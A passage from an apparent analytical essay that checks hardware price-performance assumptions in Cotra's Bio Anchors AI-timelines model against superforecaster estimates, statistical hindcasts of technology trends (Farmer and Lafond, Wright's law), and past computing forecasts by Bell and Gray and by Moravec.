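The superforecasters gave no ceiling, but we can calculate totals by assuming their halving times hold until 2100. A halving time of 4.1 years gives 5.5 orders of magnitude in 75 years, or 46% of twelve. The superforecasters and Cotra therefore nearly agree on the total but disagree about how soon it will arrive. Without a ceiling, halving times from 7.5 to 2.6 years correspond to fractions from 0.25 to about 0.7.

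The pace differs partly because the tournament question concerned the retail price of a widely used processor, which excluded the AI-specific gains that Cotra had counted. Over the longer run, Cotra also put more weight on new technologies such as optical computing. Some forecasting teams worked from outdated prices, and their forecasts of price-performance for 2024 were too low.

The drop from 46% to 20% is not all due to hardware. Hadshar names spending as the single biggest cause, and some arithmetic for 2050 shows why:

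- **Hardware.** At the superforecasters' pace, a dollar buys about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2050. Cotra's forecast is 4.1 × 10²⁰, which is 0.9 orders of magnitude higher.
- **Spending.** Their median for the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million. With a doubling time of 8.4 years, this reaches about $275 million in 2050. Cotra expected about $100 billion by 2040, at least 2.6 orders of magnitude more.

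Their faster algorithmic progress should have the opposite effect, but it seems to matter little. When Hadshar lengthened the algorithmic halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years as a check, the results barely changed. Hardware thus accounts for about a quarter of the gap in affordable computation. If it accounts for the same share of the fall in probability, changing only the price forecasts would lower the chance by 2050 from 46% to about 39%.

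The superforecasters' own view of AI differs from all these figures. With their median inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. The organisers' question defined transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in world GDP in one year. Most superforecasters probably rejected other parts of the model, including its estimates of the computation required. Those estimates can matter more than everything else in the model, and Hadshar notes that anybody who thinks little computation is required could accept the superforecasters' prices and still expect transformative AI very soon.

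### Single numbers for uncertain quantities

Matthew Barnett's main objection to Bio Anchors, in a comment on the draft, was that it combines a very wide distribution of training requirements with single numbers for prices, algorithms and spending, so the final distribution of dates leaves out uncertainty about those three. He thought that including this uncertainty would widen the distribution and, combined with his slower hardware forecast, shift it later. The report would then do little to narrow his earlier estimate that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away.

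A simple distribution over the fraction shows what a single number hides. Suppose the forecaster gives a 25% chance to a quarter, 50% to a half and 25% to three quarters, and keeps Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time and her 2025 price. The price of 10³⁰ FLOP in 2100 is then:

| Fraction | Probability | Price of 10³⁰ FLOP in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 25% | $2.5 billion |
| 1/2 | 50% | $2.5 million |
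| 3/4 | 25% | $2,500 |

Reporting only the middle row's $2.5 million omits a 50% chance that the figure is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which quantity is averaged. The average price is about $626 million, 250 times the middle figure, because the most expensive case dominates the average. Averaging computation per dollar instead makes computing look 250 times cheaper than in the middle row, because the cheapest case then dominates. It is better to report the median and the range.

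Barnett's objection is serious for the hardware forecast, but uncertainty about the fraction has much less effect on the date of transformative AI. The chance of transformative AI by 2100 rises almost in proportion to orders of magnitude, so the effects of the high and low fractions roughly cancel, and the average stays close to the 72% given by a fraction of one half. The spread of the final distribution barely changes either, because it is already so wide. The three fractions have a standard deviation of 2.1 orders of magnitude. If the training requirement has a standard deviation of five and the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is only 5.4.

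Uncertainty about the pace matters more, especially before 2050. Suppose the forecaster also gives a 25% chance to a doubling time of 2.6 years, 50% to 4.1 and 25% to 7.5, roughly following the superforecasters' range, and treats pace and fraction as independent. By 2050, price-performance has gained between 1.0 and 2.9 orders of magnitude, a nearly 80-fold range that is entirely due to the pace. By 2100, the possible gains are:

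| Gain by 2100, orders of magnitude | Probability | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 44% | A low ceiling or a very slow pace |
| 5.5 | 37.5% | The middle pace |
| 6.0 | 12.5% | The middle ceiling |
| 8.7 | 6% | A fast pace, with a ceiling high enough to allow it |

The average gain is 4.7 orders of magnitude, lower than the 5.5 given by the middle pace and middle fraction, because either a low ceiling or a slow pace is enough to hold progress back. Replacing single numbers with distributions therefore lowers the expected hardware gain even when each input's distribution looks balanced. This gives some support to Barnett's claim that the result should be later.

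A reader replied to Barnett that more uncertainty also makes very early dates more likely, so his argument should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. This is correct for uncertainty about pace, spending and algorithms, but not for uncertainty about the fraction, because raising a ceiling that is decades away doesn't make any progress happen sooner.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly criticised the use of single values for price and algorithmic efficiency. Looking back in Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Alexander thinks that using distributions instead would have allowed a more formal sensitivity analysis, which might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input and given more weight to early dates. Cotra gave readers a spreadsheet to experiment with, but her results still gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the median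 forecast in 2026.

Epoch AI's 2023 model used distributions for most of its inputs. It ran many simulations, drawing a new set of growth rates and limits for each. The median date was 2029, with a 10% chance of 2025 or earlier and a 10% chance of later than 2084. The median is early mainly because the model uses a different estimate of the training requirement than Bio Anchors and assumes faster growth in spending and faster algorithmic progress, so the result can't be used to isolate the effect that distributions would have on Bio Anchors. It does show that the late tail can be long even when the median is only a few years away.

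### Does the conclusion rest on Moore's law?

Nostalgebraist drew a broader conclusion from the hardware runs, that Bio Anchors is an elaborate way of assuming Moore's law will continue, in the loose sense that computing will keep getting cheaper. If it does, in this view, someone will eventually be able to afford any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution, and the biological detail adds little. Alexander expressed some sympathy for this in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He wrote that a model may legitimately depend on one important value, but that a sophisticated model with many parameters can mislead readers about what it depends on.

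He was less sympathetic in 2026, replying that continued hardware progress is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. Given those assumptions, the model is still useful for calculating a date. He also argued that AI was on track to reach human level before Moore's law broke down, so the issue had hardly mattered. With correct values for its other inputs, the model would have given about the dates people expected in 2026.

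The meteor comparison is too generous to the model. Hardly anybody expects a meteor this century, whereas Barnett gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic, and growth in CPU price-performance had already nearly stopped. But nostalgebraist's runs count against the strong version of the objection. Without any hardware progress, the chance by 2100 is still 34%, because of higher spending and better algorithms. Hardware progress adds the other 44 points, so the objection is about half right for 2100. It is weaker for 2050, because even a quarter of past progress would keep hardware on Cotra's path for most of the time until then.

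Alexander conceded that nostalgebraist was "spiritually correct" that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. The crucial guess turned out to be algorithmic progress, which nostalgebraist had mentioned almost as an aside. In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs of Bio Anchors and a later model by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's data. According to Alexander's summary, the forecasters had expected effective computation for training, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because computation alone grew 3.6-fold and better algorithms multiplied that by about three. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for human-level AI.

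Effective computation grew by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. Cotra's hardware trend contributes 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, and the faster recent trend for AI chips contributes only 0.17. While spending grows and algorithms improve this fast, doubling or halving the rate of hardware progress would move the projected date of transformative AI by only a year or two. Hardware becomes important again if spending reaches its limit before transformative AI arrives, and the choice of fraction becomes important later still.

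These sensitivity tests may understate the effect of hardware. Cotra's model multiplies price-performance by a separate forecast of algorithmic efficiency, as if cheaper computing did not affect how quickly algorithms improve. Barnett suggested in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that algorithmic progress may depend on hardware progress. If cheaper experiments lead to better algorithms, slower hardware progress would delay transformative AI by more than the tests indicate.

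## Statistical tests of extrapolating technology trends

All the projections so far assume that a technology's past rate of improvement is a guide to its later rate. Researchers can test this assumption with a hindcast, fitting a method to data up to some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Because computing is only one case, *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) pooled the records of dozens of technologies. It extended each trend without discounting the past rate of improvement and measured how far later costs deviated from the trend. Its error formula can be used to estimate how unusual it would be for only half of past progress to recur.

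### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond started with yearly costs for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. The list includes transistors, computer memory, solar panels, DNA sequencing, Japanese beer, US milk and many industrial chemicals. They dropped 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, leaving 53. Most records are short, often only 15 or 20 years. Rates of improvement differ widely. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year and that of aluminium by about 2%.

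Their model describes the natural logarithm of cost, y. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t.

Farmer and Lafond modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K, which differs between technologies. Their effects last, so if an invention unexpectedly halves the cost of a chip, the forecast for every later year halves too. The more common practice is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost, which treats each departure from the line as temporary, so an unusually cheap year has no effect on later ones. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially at short horizons.

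The estimated drift is the total change in y over the last m years, divided by m. Only the first and last observations affect the result, so this is equivalent to counting the orders of magnitude gained and dividing by the number of years. The forecast extends that rate for τ years from the latest cost. With 60 years of data and a 75-year horizon, the central forecast is a further gain of 75/60, or 1.25, times the past gain.

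### Two sources of error

The forecast can go wrong because of what happens later or because the estimated drift was wrong to begin with. Each future year adds an independent shock with variance K², so τ years add K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m noisy yearly changes, which gives it a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies any mistake in it by τ, and this contributes K²τ²/m to the squared error. Together,

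**expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).**

The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. At shorter horizons the shocks matter more, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of time. Beyond that point the mistaken drift matters more, and the error grows almost in proportion to time. Collecting more data shrinks only the second term. (A further factor allows for not knowing K exactly. It doubles the squared error with five years of data but adds less than 4% with sixty.)

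To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from every possible date in every record. At each date, they estimated the drift and K from the latest five yearly changes, then forecast every later year for which they had data. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than twenty years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's estimated K to make errors comparable across technologies such as milk and memory chips. Because forecasts from overlapping periods are not independent, they also simulated many artificial datasets of the same shape to see what errors the model would produce by chance.

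Errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to shocks that persist. In the corrected model, a shock v changes cost in the year it occurs and again, by a proportion θ, in the next:

y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}.

A θ of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every horizon. When the record and horizon are both long, this value multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9, and the typical error by about 1.4.

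The correction is partly ad hoc, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to fit the forecast errors. Estimating θ separately for each technology gave an average of only about 0.25. They thought a single value for all technologies was probably wrong, but their records were too short to support separate values. The correction may also partly compensate for changes in the drift, which the model assumes is constant.

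### Seventy-five years from sixty

Farmer and Lafond estimated K for several kinds of hardware, which is enough to project computing to 2100, although they did not do this themselves. With m = 60 and τ = 75, τ + τ²/m is 75 + 93.75 = 168.75, and its square root is 13.0. Transistors have a K of 0.24, so the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.24 × 13.0 = 3.1 in natural logarithms. Dividing by 2.303 gives 1.35 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 23 in either direction.

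| Hardware | Past gain, orders of magnitude a year | K | Standard deviation after 75 years, orders of magnitude | With persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.22 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Hard disks | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| DRAM | 0.20 | 0.38 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

None of the three is computation per dollar, but the bottom row is probably the closest match. In Nordhaus's record, the standard deviation of the pace of progress from decade to decade between 1945 and 2006 was about 0.08 orders of magnitude a year. Transistor noise would produce only 0.04 even with persistent shocks, while DRAM noise would produce 0.07. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are noisier. Their fitted line gives a K of 0.37 for a technology that gains 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and transistors were unusually steady for how fast they improved.

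Computing gained twelve orders of magnitude in sixty years, which extrapolates to fifteen in 75 years. A forecast of half the past progress is six orders of magnitude, or nine below the trend. That gap is nearly five standard deviations with transistor noise and about three with DRAM noise. Even with DRAM noise, the 95% range is roughly 9 to 21 orders of magnitude, well above six. Ordinary bad luck around a steady trend therefore can't justify forecasting only half of past progress. A forecaster would need a reason to expect the trend itself to change.

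The comparison is very different if the trend comes from recent data. Epoch AI's trend for GPUs from 2006 to 2021 extrapolates to 9.2 orders of magnitude over 75 years. With only fifteen years of data, the second error term is four times as large as before, and the standard deviation is about 3.0 even with transistor noise. A gain of six orders of magnitude or less would then have about a 15% chance. A discount of one half is therefore fairly mild for the recent record, though it is drastic for the long one. The choice of record affects the forecast more than the noise does.

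Farmer and Lafond give some support to using the longer record. When they increased m from 4 to 16, forecast errors fell roughly as expected if the drift is stable, and the pattern held up to 35 years for the five technologies with enough data. This favours Cotra's reluctance to project a single slow decade across the century. It does not rebut Barnett's argument that chip manufacturing has entered a period of diminishing returns, because old data help only if the process that produced them is still running.

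Forecasts of half and three quarters of past progress differ by three orders of magnitude. With noise like DRAM's, the formula gives a standard deviation of about the same size, so even in 2100 the final price of computing would not clearly show which fraction had been the better forecast in 2025.

### Production instead of time

Extending a trend over time treats progress as something that arrives with the calendar. The main alternative is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft costs, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If x is the logarithm of cumulative production, the law is

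y = y₀ + ωx,

where ω is negative. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such formulas on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law forecast best, with extrapolation over time close behind and slightly worse at long horizons. A formula that combined time with production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

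Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison with the random-walk approach on 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by basing its forecasts on how much of each product manufacturers actually went on to make, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Its forecasts were still only slightly better. When one method overestimated a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

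Wright's law and a trend over time give similar results because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, Wright's law implies that cost changes at the steady rate ωr, as it does in a trend over time. Adding up production over many years also smooths out the booms and slumps that would distinguish the two methods. For transistors, cumulative production grew by 0.582 a year in natural logarithms, and ω was −0.849. Their product is −0.494, close to the measured drift of −0.498.

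The two methods give different projections when production growth changes, as it must at some point before 2100. At its past rate, cumulative transistor production would rise by 19 orders of magnitude in 75 years. Suppose instead that spending on a component grows only 3% a year, the rate Cotra assumed for GDP. Spending is production times cost, so it grows at (1 + ω)r. Transistor production would then grow by about 22% a year, and cost would fall by about 15% a year. The last column of the table gives the resulting gain, and the two noise columns show how much yearly variation each method leaves unexplained.

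| Hardware | Noise, trend over time | Noise, Wright's law | Fall in cost per doubling of production | Gain over 75 years if spending grows 3% a year, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.240 | 0.226 | 44% | 5.4 |
| DRAM | 0.383 | 0.380 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Hard disks | 0.314 | 0.364 | 47% | 9.9 |

The transistor figure is close to half of twelve orders of magnitude, but only by luck, since small differences in ω move it from two to ten. The calculation still gives a reason to discount future progress. If progress depends on production, and spending on chips can't outgrow the economy forever, progress slows even without any physical limit.

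That conclusion assumes that production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this, and the causation may run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. A forecaster also has to decide which production to count. For equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that defensible ways of sharing experience between product types and regions lead to substantially different projections, even at the same learning rate. For computing, the equivalent question is whether GPUs benefit only from experience making GPUs or from experience making all chips.

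### Which way the errors go

Discounting all extrapolated trends would make sense if they were usually too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond found in their hindcasts that progress at longer horizons was slightly slower than forecast. They found no significant bias up to eleven years ahead, and they had fewer technologies to test beyond that.

In a better-known comparison, by contrast, all the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred, according to Tsai and colleagues' review of trend extrapolation. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, for six energy technologies: nuclear electricity, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar modules, and two kinds of electrolysis cell for making hydrogen. They generated forecasts from several past dates, using expert opinion, trends over time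 and Wright's law, and checked them against costs in 2019.

The statistical methods did better than the experts, whose ranges missed the true cost much more often. But the middle forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the research centres involved. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and market forces. If so, the six results are closer to one observation than to six, and they come from a decade when governments were deliberately pushing several of these costs down. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

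Later work on the same sector found a result in the same direction. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) describes a comparison of actual solar, wind and battery costs with 150 long-term scenarios from 40 studies. Current prices had already matched about half of the cost projections for 2050, pv magazine reports, and some 2050 forecasts for large solar plants were 30% above current prices. The comparison tests published scenarios rather than mechanical extensions of a trend, so it is better evidence about analysts' caution than about whether trends continue.

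Nuclear power is the obvious counterexample. Farmer and Lafond mention that, for several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the trend in space launch improved after about 2010, when costs began falling faster for each doubling of cumulative payload. Neither the slight slowdown in the broad sample nor the unexpectedly fast progress in energy comes close to justifying a general rule of one half.

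One newer method uses reference classes more strictly than counting orders of magnitude does. Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need, then projected its costs using learning rates from technologies of a similar type. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) reports that the projected ranges overlapped by 83–100% with actual costs for onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power. Experts don't have to guess future prices, which they do badly. The method would be harder to apply to computing, because computing is such an outlier.

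### Short horizons and surviving technologies

The main hindcasts stop at twenty years. Farmer and Lafond also ran a version that went up to 73 years and found much the same pattern, but the results beyond 34 years come from a single record, for US milk. The longest possible forecast for transistors is 32 years. They suggest in a footnote that constant exponential progress may be a reasonable approximation for computers only over spans of about fifty years or less, since longer studies show the rate changing. A forecast to 2100 from sixty years of data is well outside the range over which anyone has checked the formula.

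The choice of technologies probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. The database's compilers used what they could find in published work, much of it written to illustrate falling costs. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which products that fail early rarely have. Lafond and colleagues warn of a "strong sample bias". Many of the chemical records come from a 1972 book, so they end just before the oil crisis raised the cost of raw materials for many of those products.

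Dropping the 13 technologies without significant improvement adds to the problem. Farmer and Lafond excluded them based on their complete records, but a forecaster partway through would not have known which trends were going to fail. Repeating the analysis on random halves of the sample changed the results little, which rules out dependence on a few odd cases, but any random half of a biased sample has the same bias. For computing, which is already known to have improved for decades, the missing cases that matter are technologies that improved quickly for a long time and then stopped.

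*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond et al., 2026) comes closer to testing long horizons. It forecasts how widely people would adopt each of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. The central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of actual adoption, even when made decades ahead and when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual spread. But the paper tests forecasts of adoption rather than cost, and every technology in the sample had already matured when it was chosen. Nobody knows whether computing has made 5% or 95% of its eventual gains in price-performance.

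None of these studies tests the rule that a fraction of past progress will recur. A direct test would compare the orders of magnitude gained in two long, completed periods for each of many technologies. The 38-year transistor record allows one comparison, between two periods of about nineteen years. Twenty-year hindcasts can provide evidence against a version of the rule in which progress slows immediately, and the small bias that Farmer and Lafond found suggests that such slowdowns are not typical. These hindcasts cannot test Cotra's version, in which progress slows only after about fifty years.

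## How past projections of computing progress turned out

A few forecasters published figures for computing twenty to fifty years ahead, and enough time has passed to check them. These forecasts are a harder test than a hindcast, because the forecaster had to choose a measure without knowing which kinds of machine would succeed. But they don't give a reliable success rate, because there are too few of them and famous forecasts are not a representative sample.

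### Bell and Gray's fifty years

In *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997), Gordon Bell and Jim Gray of Microsoft projected computing progress to 2047. Processor speed, storage capacity and transmission rates were all growing about 1.6-fold a year, or 100-fold a decade. If that continued, the computers of 2047 would be ten billion times as powerful as those of 1997. Bell and Gray considered it safe to predict at least a 100,000-fold increase. For that figure, they assumed that the chip industry would meet its own roadmap, with 450 times as many transistors on a chip by 2010, and that growth would then slow to 16% a year.

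Twenty-nine of the fifty years had passed by 2026. The faster path implies a gain of 1.6²⁹, or about 830,000-fold, over that time, and the slower one about 4,800-fold. How actual progress compares depends on how we measure "powerful".

For raw speed, the faster path proved almost exactly right. Bell and Gray mention a 1994 Sun workstation whose processor ran 165 million instructions a second. Growth of 1.6-fold a year from there gives 86 trillion by 2022, and NVIDIA's RTX 4090, released that year, performs about 83 trillion FLOP/s. The forecast was somewhat less accurate than this match suggests, because an instruction is not the same as a floating-point operation, and the graphics card reaches that speed only on work it can split into thousands of parallel pieces.

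Price-performance grew more slowly. The last two rows below chain together the growth rates measured by Nordhaus and then by Coyle and Hampton. The 2026 figures extend the CPU series at its rate since 2015 and the GPU series at 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI found for AI chips.

| Path from 1997 | Gain by 2022 | Gain by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell and Gray, 1.6-fold a year | 127,000 | 830,000 |
| Bell and Gray, slower path | 2,700 | 4,800 |
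| Price-performance, GPUs after 2005 | 13,000 | 65,000 |
| Price-performance, CPUs after 2005 | 1,300 | 1,500 |

GPUs ended up between the two paths, about 13 times short of the faster one. CPUs fell below even the slower one.

Bell and Gray did not foresee this split. They expected the ordinary processor to gain only slightly more parallelism, and they thought clusters of separate computers were unlikely to suit scientific work. Seven years later, Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintoshes into a machine that ran more than 10 trillion operations a second. Speed kept growing, but mostly through designs that Bell and Gray had considered unpromising. They had warned that "our grasp of future technologies is probably completely wrong". This is a point in favour of extrapolating the overall trend, since a forecast built up from the designs that seemed promising would have been much lower.

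### Are hardware forecasts usually too cautious?

Bell and Gray observed that hardware forecasts had usually been conservative, while Bell's own software forecasts had been optimistic. Their hardware example is Bell's 1975 prediction that a $1 million time-shared computer with eight megabytes of memory would sell for $8,000 in 1997. At the 20% annual decline they give for complete systems, $1 million would fall to about $7,400 over those 22 years, so extrapolating that trend would have given nearly the same figure. They judged the prediction accurate, although Bell was assessing his own forecast and they quote no actual 1997 price. Bell did not predict that mass production would push prices down further or that people would buy 100 million personal computers a year.

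Some of the milestones in the 1997 essay were later than its own growth rate implied. Bell and Gray expected a computer capable of 100 trillion operations a second in about 2030, but growth of 1.6-fold a year from the Sun workstation reaches that speed in 2022. They also cited an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and thought computers could match it by 2047. A single H100 already performs about that many in 16-bit arithmetic, but it is not the wearable assistant they had in mind and has far less memory than the ten terabytes they wanted.

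Other hardware forecasts that Bell and Gray mention were too high. The industry roadmap behind their slower path called for eight-gigabyte memory chips by 2010. The largest chips mass-produced that year held half a gigabyte, so the roadmap was 16 times too high after only 16 years. In 1962, an engineering journal asked contributors to describe the world fifty years later, and one of them, Camras, expected a small memory pack to hold 10²⁰ bits. That is 12.5 million terabytes, while the largest hard disks in 2012 held four terabytes. Bell and Gray thought that reaching his figure even by 2047 would require some new material.

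The claim about conservative hardware forecasts therefore seems too strong as a general rule. It seems fairer to say that forecasters who extended a measured trend in price or speed did well, while targets for particular components were much less reliable.

Software forecasts, by contrast, could be too optimistic. In 1960, Bell guessed that useful speech recognition was twenty years away, but by his own account progress was little more than half as fast as that. In 1969, a panel of experts convened for the US Navy thought that people would commonly talk to computers by 1978 at the latest. Nearly twenty years after 1978, the main uses of speech input were still controlling programs and writing reports in narrow fields.

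### Moravec's brain-sized computers

The roboticist Hans Moravec made both kinds of forecast at once. To predict when a computer could match the brain, he needed an estimate of the brain's processing power as well as a price trend. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) bases that estimate on the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second.

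Moravec had used lower figures before that, and the dates he forecast also changed. The table combines his history of his forecasts, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), with a passage from his 1988 book that Paul Christiano quotes in a discussion of it.

| Made in | Operations a second | Machine | Expected by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 | Nobody funded it |
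| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 2000 | Supercomputers were faster by 1998 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Virginia Tech's cluster cost $6 million in 2004 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $1,000 personal computer | 2030 | Graphics cards exceeded this by 2022 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 | Nearly met in 2022 |

The last two outcomes again use the RTX 4090, which launched at $1,599. It offers about five times the speed per dollar that Moravec's 1988 forecast required, eight years early. (In 2004, he remembered the 1988 price as $10,000, which would have made the forecast even easier to meet.) *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that the necessary hardware would arrive in cheap machines sometime in the 2020s, which was right. The RTX 4090 runs at 83% of the speed in that forecast, and its launch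 price is about $900 in 1998 dollars. This comparison ignores the cost of the rest of the computer, but the forecast period also has several years left.

His forecast for 1984 failed because he assumed that somebody would spend billions of dollars, and nobody did. The price trend behind it, a hundredfold fall in the cost of a transistor every decade, did not cause the failure. According to Moravec, AI researchers' machines stayed at about a million instructions a second from the 1950s until around 1990. Falling prices instead let the researchers replace million-dollar mainframes with workstations that cost tens of thousands of dollars.

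In 1978, Moravec wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that machines might reach human equivalence within the next decade, but they did not. Readers disagree about what he predicted in 1988. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long criticized estimating AI dates from biology, describes Moravec's argument as wrong in the discussion under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). Christiano replied that this was uncharitable. He read Moravec's date of 2010 as referring to hardware in a $10 million supercomputer, and thought the prediction was that AI would arrive at some point between 2010 and 2030. Another commenter pointed to a heading in the 1988 book that puts human equivalence forty years away, which would be 2028.

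That date has not arrived yet and is no longer outlandish. Astral Codex Ten reports that current forecasts of human-level AI range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so the 1988 forecast should not be counted as a failure. But the hardware alone was clearly not enough. Moravec's figure is the computation needed to run a brain-like program, and training one takes far more. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train. A computer running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need about 32 years to do that training.

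Moravec had argued that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked which researchers he meant. If he meant the typical researcher, Hanson observed, a government could speed up AI enormously by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. This is a good objection to dating AI from the price of a personal computer. The computation available to the best-funded laboratories depends on how much they will spend, which a price trend can't predict.

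Ray Kurzweil also tied AI to the falling price of computing. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he predicted in about 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s, so it is too early to judge his date as well. But the accelerating price-performance curve he popularised overstates recent growth for AI chips about threefold.

### Cotra and the superforecasters against recent prices

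Cotra's 2020 forecast is only six years old, but it includes a figure for 2025, so we can already check it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a figure for 2024. These two figures and Cotra's 2022 revision are not directly comparable, because her 2020 figure uses rental prices, her revision assumes bulk discounts and fuller use of each chip, and the tournament asked for a retail price. The next table therefore compares each forecast with an observed value that uses roughly the same definition.

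| Forecast | Forecast, FLOP per dollar | Observed, FLOP per dollar | Basis of the observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | H100 rented at $2.74 an hour in October 2026 |
| Cotra in 2022, for 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | H100 and GB300 at 2025 purchase prices |
| Superforecasters in 2022, for 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | RTX 4090 at its 2022 launch price |

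The values based on purchase prices assume the owner runs the chip for three years, and they leave out the electricity and buildings that rental prices include. The retail value also assumes the chip runs at a third of its peak speed. The GB300 figure is the H100 figure multiplied by Epoch AI's ratio of performance per dollar, which may overstate the gain in 16-bit arithmetic.

Cotra's projection was very accurate on her original definition. Her curve reaches 5.3 × 10¹⁷ in 2026, about the same as the observed value adjusted for inflation since 2020. The match is partly luck, because rental prices had risen by October 2026 and a newer chip might offer better value than an H100. Her revised figure is also reasonable, since it lies between the values for an older chip and a newer one.

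Cotra's 2020 forecast looks poor when compared with an estimate that uses different definitions. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the best GPUs provided 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, ten times what Cotra had forecast for 2025. Hadshar therefore counts both Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters' as inaccurate. Most of that tenfold gap comes from the discounts and better utilisation that Cotra corrected for in 2022, so it is weak evidence about how fast the chips improved.

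This doesn't explain the superforecasters' error. They were asked about retail prices, and the RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022, the month forecasting closed. If a high-end gaming card counts as a widely used processor, their median forecast for 2024 was less than half of what a buyer could already get. The card would deliver 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in about five months if it always ran at its peak, which is the most generous assumption. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate was also outside their 90% range, which ended at 1.5 × 10¹⁸.

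One reason is that some of the teams worked from outdated prices. The long-run pace they projected was also cautious. Some of the teams noted that price-performance had historically improved tenfold every decade, but the group's median halving time of 4.1 years implies a tenfold gain every 13.6 years.

The outdated starting point also makes that halving time hard to interpret, because Hadshar inferred it from the median forecasts for 2024 and 2050, which imply an 81-fold gain. If we keep the 2050 forecast but start from Epoch AI's 4.2 × 10¹⁸, the gain shrinks to about 13-fold and the halving time lengthens to nearly seven years. The superforecasters would presumably have raised their 2050 forecast had they known the current price, so neither halving time is a very good guide to how fast they expected progress to be.

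### A good hardware forecast and a bad algorithmic one

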